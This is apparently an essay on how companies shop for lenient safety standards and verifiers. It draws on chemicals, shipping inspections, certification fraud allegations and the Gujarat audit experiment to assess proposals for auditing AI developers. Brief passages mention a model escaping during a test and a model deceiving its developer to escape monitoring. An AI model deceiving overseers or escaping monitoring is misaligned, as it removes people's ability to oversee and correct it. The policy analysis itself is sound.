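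King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme in 2000 with data on 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used government records of toxic releases and weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry.

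Larger, better-known companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and so were companies that polluted more than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have seemed to pollute more at the start because they reported their releases more carefully. The safest conclusion is that the program did not make members improve faster.

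The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest this may be because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, membership shielded companies from pressure without changing their conduct, the harm that critics of standard shopping fear.

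From 2005 the association required outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used this change to compare members with other chemical companies, following 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Severe accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the two results weaken the view that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care simply because it had outside auditors, who can check whether a company follows its own targets but can't make those targets stricter.

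Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and noted that it had few members, faced little economic competition and had a powerful regulator behind it.

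Andrew King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective industry programmes tend to have outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care had such a forum and later added the checks.

The leading AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, so each could watch the others closely. But they compete for customers, staff and investment much more fiercely than the utilities did, and a careless developer may gain an advantage. The Seoul commitments and the developers' own policies resemble early Responsible Care, since nobody expels a developer that falls short. The EU code is closer to the nuclear case because the AI Office can enforce the binding AI Act against a signatory that ignores the code.

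### Ships and the ports that inspect them

A merchant ship falls under the law of the country where its owner registers it. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners and often offer lower taxes and fewer restrictions on crews. Safety rules are mostly the same everywhere because they come from international conventions, but each country enforces them on the ships it registers, and some enforce them badly. Shipowners can therefore choose who enforces much the same rules, as the banks did when they chose among supervisors.

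Many registries also leave inspections to classification societies, private organisations that the shipowner selects and pays. The tanker *Erika* moved to the Italian society RINA in 1998 and broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. French courts later held RINA partly responsible. The switch shows how easily an owner could change inspectors, though it doesn't prove that the *Erika*'s owner wanted a more lenient one.

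Ports responded to weak registries by inspecting foreign ships themselves. In 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate these inspections under what is now called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. Inspectors can detain a ship under any flag until its owner repairs serious faults. They did so in 4.18% of inspections in 2025, up from 4.03% in 2024, according to the Paris MoU (2026), and authorities banned 19 ships from the region's ports.

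The organisation also publishes each flag's record over three years. The figures below come from the Paris MoU's *White List* (2026) and *Black List* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share of inspections | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
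| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Malta and the Bahamas run open registries, and their ships do nearly as well as Norway's. An open registry isn't necessarily lax, so a shipowner who chooses a foreign flag may want lower taxes rather than weaker inspections. Inspectors visit risky ships more often, so these shares are higher than they would be for randomly selected ships.

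The lists allow for chance. The Paris MoU starts from a detention rate of 7%, so a flag with N inspections should have 0.07 × N detentions. It then adds a margin, and a flag is on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

For Cameroon's 138 inspections, this gives 9.7 + 0.5 + 4.9, or about 15 detentions, and Cameroon had 44. A flag is on the white list if its detentions fall below the expected number minus the same margin, and on the grey list if they fall in between. Hansa, a shipping magazine, reports that 40 of the 69 flags in the current assessment are white, 19 grey and ten black.

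The lists feed into each ship's risk profile, which determines how often inspectors board it. A shipowner who saves money by using a badly run flag can therefore expect to lose some of it to extra inspections and delays. The Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), also covers the performance of classification societies, so a lenient society can't easily escape notice by working with a lenient flag.

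Ships that never call at these ports avoid their inspections, but other regions have similar agreements. The Tokyo MoU, which covers Asia and the Pacific, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*. Inspectors boarded 19,980 ships, about two-thirds of those operating in the region, and found faults in 65% of inspections. The detention rate was falling but had not returned to its pre-pandemic level.

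Shipping is the most encouraging of these cases, because the countries where a ship docks check for what its country of registration may have neglected. The EU AI Act works similarly, since it covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, whichever framework the developer cites.

The comparison has limits. An inspector can see that a fire door doesn't close, and fire doors made up 3.1% of the faults that European inspectors recorded in 2025, according to Hansa. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model would help a terrorist. A port can also hold a ship at the quay, whereas a regulator can't retrieve a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

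The published lists also depend on large numbers of inspections. A flag needs at least 30 inspections to be assessed. At that minimum, the expected number of detentions is 2.1 and the margin is 2.8, so even a flag with no detentions would be grey. Under the same formula, if officials inspected ten models from one AI developer, they would have to stop three before the developer was blacklisted. There are so few major AI developers that regulators will have to judge each model on its own evidence instead of relying on league tables.

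### Security certificates and the Delve allegations

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses how the supplier protects data, or for a certificate under ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Suppliers choose and pay the assessor for both. Some also use software that collects the evidence automatically and is advertised as giving a quick result.

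In March 2026 the anonymous blogger deepdelver accused one such platform, the American start-up Delve, of fraud. The post, *Delve* (2026), alleges that the company fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they fully complied. IANS reports in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that the accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be legally liable. Inc. reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard templates. It also reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x are moving to rival platforms.

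The accusations remain unproven, and fabricating audits is different from standard shopping. Clients who believed their audits were real were victims, while any who chose Delve because its auditors asked few questions were shopping for a verifier. Nobody has established how many clients, if any, chose Delve for that reason, so the episode is weak evidence that companies shop for lenient certifiers.

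The largest AI developers are less exposed to this problem than small software companies. Their known ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are accredited, and journalists and rivals watch the developers closely. Many smaller companies that build on those developers' models face less scrutiny and have fewer compliance staff, so a fast, cheap certificate may appeal to them more.

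## What could stop shopping without a single standard?

Port inspections catch badly run ships while still letting owners choose where to register them. AI regulators could likewise let developers choose among frameworks but limit the benefits of choosing a lax one. There are good reasons to keep the choice. Nobody knows yet how best to test whether a model would help a terrorist, and several organisations trying different methods may find out sooner than one committee. Frameworks also suit different uses, since one with strict rules on biological weapons may not cover hiring. And one bad revision does less damage when alternatives exist. When the White House ordered topics deleted from the NIST framework, the EU code and ISO/IEC 42001 did not change.

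### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a market in which companies choose their regulator. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a market would regulate. They argue that legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough for AI, and that industry standards bodies might be able to but don't answer to voters. Under their scheme, a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the field must then buy the services of one of these regulators, which sets detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.

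For biological weapons, the government would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed company to attack their models to find weaknesses. An expert group would license these companies. It would start with the general principle that a company's tests should justify high confidence that a model doesn't help people outside governments make certain toxins, and make the requirement more specific as it learned.

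Developers could switch regulators, so a regulator might attract clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that the licence sets the quality of regulation and leaves regulators to compete on cost and efficiency. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke a licence. Rival regulators would have a reason to expose a cheat, and officials might only have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark concede that none of this works if governments neglect the audits. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the American aviation regulator's weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings.

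This answer is convincing where harm is frequent. If cars under a strict regulator crash once per million miles and cars under a lenient one crash twice, the government should see about 100 crashes against 200 after 100 million miles each, a gap too wide to be luck. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison. The expert group would therefore have to judge a regulator by its methods, and a lenient regulator would keep its licence if the group couldn't tell a thorough test from a weak one.

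The market for the most capable models may also be too small for competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies could hardly support them. If three regulators shared five developers, each would have one or two clients. A regulator that offended one could lose half or all of its income, a larger share than the Office of Thrift Supervision got from Washington Mutual.

### Certificates that limit liability

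Dean Ball, a policy researcher at several American think tanks, borrowed the idea of competing regulators but made joining voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit their members once a year. A certified developer couldn't be sued for damages when a customer misuses its model to harm someone. The protection wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model escaping during a test, and it would lapse if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

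Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with the telephone network, whose operators don't compensate victims of phone fraud. He also thinks lawsuits would leave judges and juries with no particular expertise to set the first real safety standards.

This protection is the same whether the most lenient body or the strictest certifies a developer. Ball's safeguard is that the commission can revoke the licence of a private body it finds negligent, and every developer the body certified then loses its protection. A developer that joins a lenient body therefore risks losing its protection because of other members' conduct.

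How well this deters depends on how often failures are discovered. Suppose the protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and joining a lenient body saves it $20 million a year in safety work. If each member loses one year's protection when the body loses its licence, joining is profitable unless the yearly chance of that happening is above 10%. With four members, the chance reaches 10% if each has a 2.6% yearly chance of a failure serious enough for the commission to revoke the licence. That is plausible for fraud or cyberattacks, but much less so for a biological weapon. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry.

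Ball suggests several adjustments to the plan, one of which is to end the protection at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, the developer would have only a presumption that it took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. That would restore some pressure against shopping where the flat reward is most dangerous. Without such a limit, the plan would remove one of the few existing checks on shopping in misuse cases, which is that a victim's lawyer can ask a jury why the defendant ignored a stricter framework.

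### A minimum for every accepted framework

A law can accept several frameworks and still require each of them to meet a floor. This helps audiences that can't tell the frameworks apart, who can conclude from a claim only that the developer met the easiest one. In the earlier example, four equally strict frameworks each wrongly passed 20% of inadequate developers, and a listener who heard that a developer had passed at least one could be 63% confident that it was adequate. If a floor cut wrongful passes to 5% per framework, and adequate developers still passed each one 90% of the time, the listener could be 84% confident. That is slightly more confidence than a pass on a single framework named in advance would justify without the floor.

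California uses a floor to decide which federal rules can replace its own incident reporting, but that provision is too new to have a record. A floor does little if the people who check compliance don't enforce it. In shipping, which has a long record, European inspectors detained Cameroon's ships about 24 times as often as Norway's, though both fleets were under much the same safety rules.

With a floor, someone also has to decide whether two frameworks are equivalent. Since each may be stricter on different points, an official would need technical staff to compare them risk by risk. The abandoned Colorado act shows how legislators can undermine a floor by accepting popular frameworks by name without testing them against it.

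### An official list, and an explanation from those who leave it

An authority can instead publish a list of the frameworks that count. A short list limits how many chances an inadequate developer gets to pass. If the list has ten frameworks like those in the example, passing at least one gives 53% confidence that the developer is adequate, compared with 73% if the list has two.

There is little evidence that lists work. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018, and nobody has shown that it improved security. Lists also attract lobbyists and favour established frameworks over better new ones.

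The EU uses one reference framework, the code, and expects developers that decline it to show how their own measures compare, for instance through a gap analysis. A company then can't answer a question about outside evaluators by describing its management system. A careful developer with unusual methods has to do some extra paperwork but can keep those methods.

Forestry offers some support for comparing frameworks, since the industry's own timber label adopted stricter rules after campaigners publicly compared it with the Forest Stewardship Council's. But a gap analysis for the EU goes to the AI Office, so campaigners may never see it. The company also writes the analysis itself, so the analysis could hide differences in effort, as a crosswalk does. The AI Office could reduce that problem by asking the company for results on the same tests that signatories run.

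### Publishing failed attempts

A developer that fails three frameworks and passes the fourth can cite the pass without mentioning the failures. If it had to publish all four results, a listener in the example would conclude that the developer was almost certainly inadequate. The rating agencies' 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general was a version of this remedy, but the market for mortgage securities had already collapsed, so the agreement is little evidence of how disclosure works in normal times.

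Requiring developers to disclose failed assessments can discourage good developers from attempting the stricter frameworks. An adequate developer that attempts all four frameworks has a 34% chance of failing at least one and having to disclose it, while a developer that attempts only the easiest has nothing to disclose. The rule would work better if developers had to register each assessment before it began and if the authority also asked them why they had not attempted the stricter frameworks. Even then, a company could hire a consultant to run a private rehearsal and register only once it was sure it would pass.

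### Penalties for misleading claims

California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois has adopted almost the same prohibition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. Like California's law, it exempts good-faith statements.

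A ban on misleading safety claims is easy to administer because it needs no list of approved frameworks. It applies to a company that claims a certificate it doesn't hold. But a company that shops for a lenient standard usually makes true claims, so an attorney general would have to persuade a court that a true statement about a certificate misled people about something else. Companies may also respond by saying less about safety, which would leave outsiders with less to compare.

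The fines are small too. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. The first fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A company that earned $10 million in profit from contracts it won with a misleading claim would come out ahead even if it was certain to be caught. S&P's settlement over its mortgage ratings was more than 1,300 times Illinois's maximum first fine.

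### Verifiers that the developer neither picks nor pays

The strongest evidence for any of these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Auditors needed a state certificate, renewed every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which was less than it cost to measure the pollution properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

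Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit;
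- engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants again, unannounced, after 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. In that sample, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The rate of false passes was 23 percentage points lower under the new system, a drop of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

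About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

A second part of the project tested whether doubling government inspections from two to four a year would help. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, found that it led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty. More checking by itself may therefore achieve little.

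Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to seem lenient even with rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The researchers also found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own.

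Applying this to AI raises three difficulties. First, an engineer can put the same probe into the same chimney, but evaluators of AI models still disagree about which tests to run. They could at least rerun each other's tests on the same version of a model. Second, AI has fewer auditors than Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If an auditor files ten false reports, a 20% sample has an 89% chance of including at least one. If an evaluator files false reports for three AI clients, the chance is only 49%, so an authority would have to recheck every report. Third, accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because the law set a limit and the regulator punished plants that exceeded it, whereas most AI frameworks let the developer set its own limit.

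The cost was modest in Gujarat, where the fixed fee was almost twice the old price of an audit. It would be higher in AI, since evaluators need rare expertise and access to secret models. A levy on developers could pay for it, as long as each developer's share didn't depend on the result of its evaluation.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act after months of negotiations that industry strongly influenced. The technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described SB 315 as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

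From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with the act's rules on safety frameworks. The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of advanced models, and can see unredacted documents. Nobody assigns auditors at random, licenses them or routinely rechecks their work. Illinois has therefore kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, with stricter rules on conflicts of interest, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the client.

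The act limits what a developer can hide. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The report has to explain any serious departure from the act's requirements and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. So a developer can't bury a finished report it dislikes, but it can still interview several auditors and hire the one that sounds most accommodating.

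The audit's larger weakness is that, as NYU Stern notes, it tests companies against their own standards. A developer could pass every year with a lenient framework but fail with a more demanding one. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which should reveal whether the framework is being followed in practice, but the act sets no limit on the risk a developer may accept.

Illinois also lets a developer follow a state-designated federal law or guidance document instead of the act. This option is broader than California's, which covers only incident reporting, but its requirements are also stricter. The federal document must have equivalent or stricter rules on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A developer must declare its choice, and if it then breaks the federal rules,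 it also violates the state act.

A different bill, introduced in Illinois in February 2026, was closer to what OpenAI had asked of California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer would be treated as meeting those conditions if it agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements or reached a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Such an agreement could be enough under SB 3444, while SB 315 gives a developer credit only to the extent that it meets the substitute rules.

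### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which no American law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can also redact the reports of its embedded assessors, including METR, and can ask for delays.

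Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Unlike a bank examiner, whom the bank can't dismiss, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report may soften the report without being asked. Long-term contracts that the developer can't end because of a finding would help, as would a right for evaluators to tell the public when they think a redaction hides something important.

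These arrangements still improve on an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in that the evaluators examine models and safeguards and can publish their findings. METR works with both companies, so it could also apply the same tests to each, although confidentiality rules may limit what it can compare in public. A delay matters most when it lasts past a model's release, because a warning can then no longer influence the decision to release it.

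### A standards body run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. If all three followed its standards, customers could compare the companies more easily, and none could gain by choosing a laxer standard than the others. But the companies would be sponsoring the standards that constrain them, as companies did in the early years of the timber industry's label and the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

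The record of those programmes suggests checking three things in the new body's rules: whether outsiders have votes, who audits the members, and whether the body can expel a company. The body would also be stronger with a regulator behind it, as the nuclear operators' institute had. A body that only publishes recommended practices would give developers one more framework to choose from.

A standard that three of the leading developers wrote together could quickly acquire legal weight. California and Illinois both require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The joint standard would be an obvious candidate to count as one of these practices, and neither law includes a test of whether it is strict enough.

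### Floors and ceilings in Congress

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which prevents them from requiring more. Both stop developers from benefiting from a state with weaker rules. A ceiling also removes any stricter state rule, so its effect on safety depends much more on how good the federal rule is.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have made large developers hire independent verification organisations that the federal government licensed and oversaw. This model resembles the proposals of Hadfield and Clark and of Ball, and DLA Piper notes that Virginia has ordered a study of it. Licensing would go beyond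 Illinois's rules, but each developer would still choose its verifier.

The draft's definitions were stricter than the states' in some places and weaker in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that deaths and damage could count towards a catastrophic risk even if they didn't come from a single incident, and that developers would have to report some safety incidents before anyone was hurt. But the definition of an incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the California and New York laws include. Under a ceiling, states could not have added these cases back.

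In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for the safety of advanced AI so far, but judged that its sweeping override of state law would make it do more harm than good. Developers have an interest in how any federal bill treats state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that one leading developer's proposal for federal rules specified the override of state laws far more fully than the methods for measuring risk. The proposal rejected a blanket safe harbour for severe harms, but offered only a single principle on liability and no workable standard.

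Obernolte introduced the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would avoid a patchwork of state rules by setting uniform national standards for audits, transparency and incident reporting, with more duties for larger developers. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, praised the bill in a press release on Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

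By December the main proposals had changed direction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which is law and none of which would override stronger state laws, so all three are floors. They differ in who would check developers and how much they would require:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could still be measured largely against its own.
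- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. A developer could cite any framework it liked, but the decision would no longer be its own.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

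The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Gujarat reform because developers would not pick their government evaluators. The evaluators' work would still need to be rechecked, because officials can be lenient too. State bank examiners, for example, were more lenient than federal examiners with the same banks.

### Would one standard be better?

The obvious way to stop shopping is to remove the choice of standard. One objection is that agreeing on a single standard takes too long. Hadfield and Clark cite an attempt to harmonise medical device regulation across countries, which began in 1992 and failed after 20 years. But the EU published its code about a year after the AI Act became law, which suggests that a single jurisdiction can move much faster than a group of them.

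A second objection is that standards involve value judgements. Engineers can measure whether a hiring tool favours men, but there are several statistical definitions of fairness, and Hadfield and Clark argue that elected governments, courts and juries should settle such questions, not a committee of technical experts. A single standard could avoid most of this dispute by covering only the gravest dangers, where governments disagree less, and leaving fairness to discrimination law. It could start with the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess.

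Critics also fear that an industry could capture a single standard more easily than several. That is true if companies have to meet every framework. If meeting any one is enough, the industry needs to weaken only one, and companies can then ignore the others even if those haven't changed.

The worry that a single standard would freeze a bad test in place applies to China's precise national standard for chatbots. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, and each question bank must contain at least 500 questions. Outsiders can easily check such a rule, but Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how it affects the quality and cost of the models. A developer could also train its model on questions much like those in the test. Regular revision and secret questions would reduce both problems but make the standard more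 expensive to maintain.

A single standard would not stop developers from shopping for a verifier. All the plants in the Gujarat experiment had the same regulator and pollution limits. Under the old system, nearly three in ten audit readings still showed a plant complying with a limit it was breaking.
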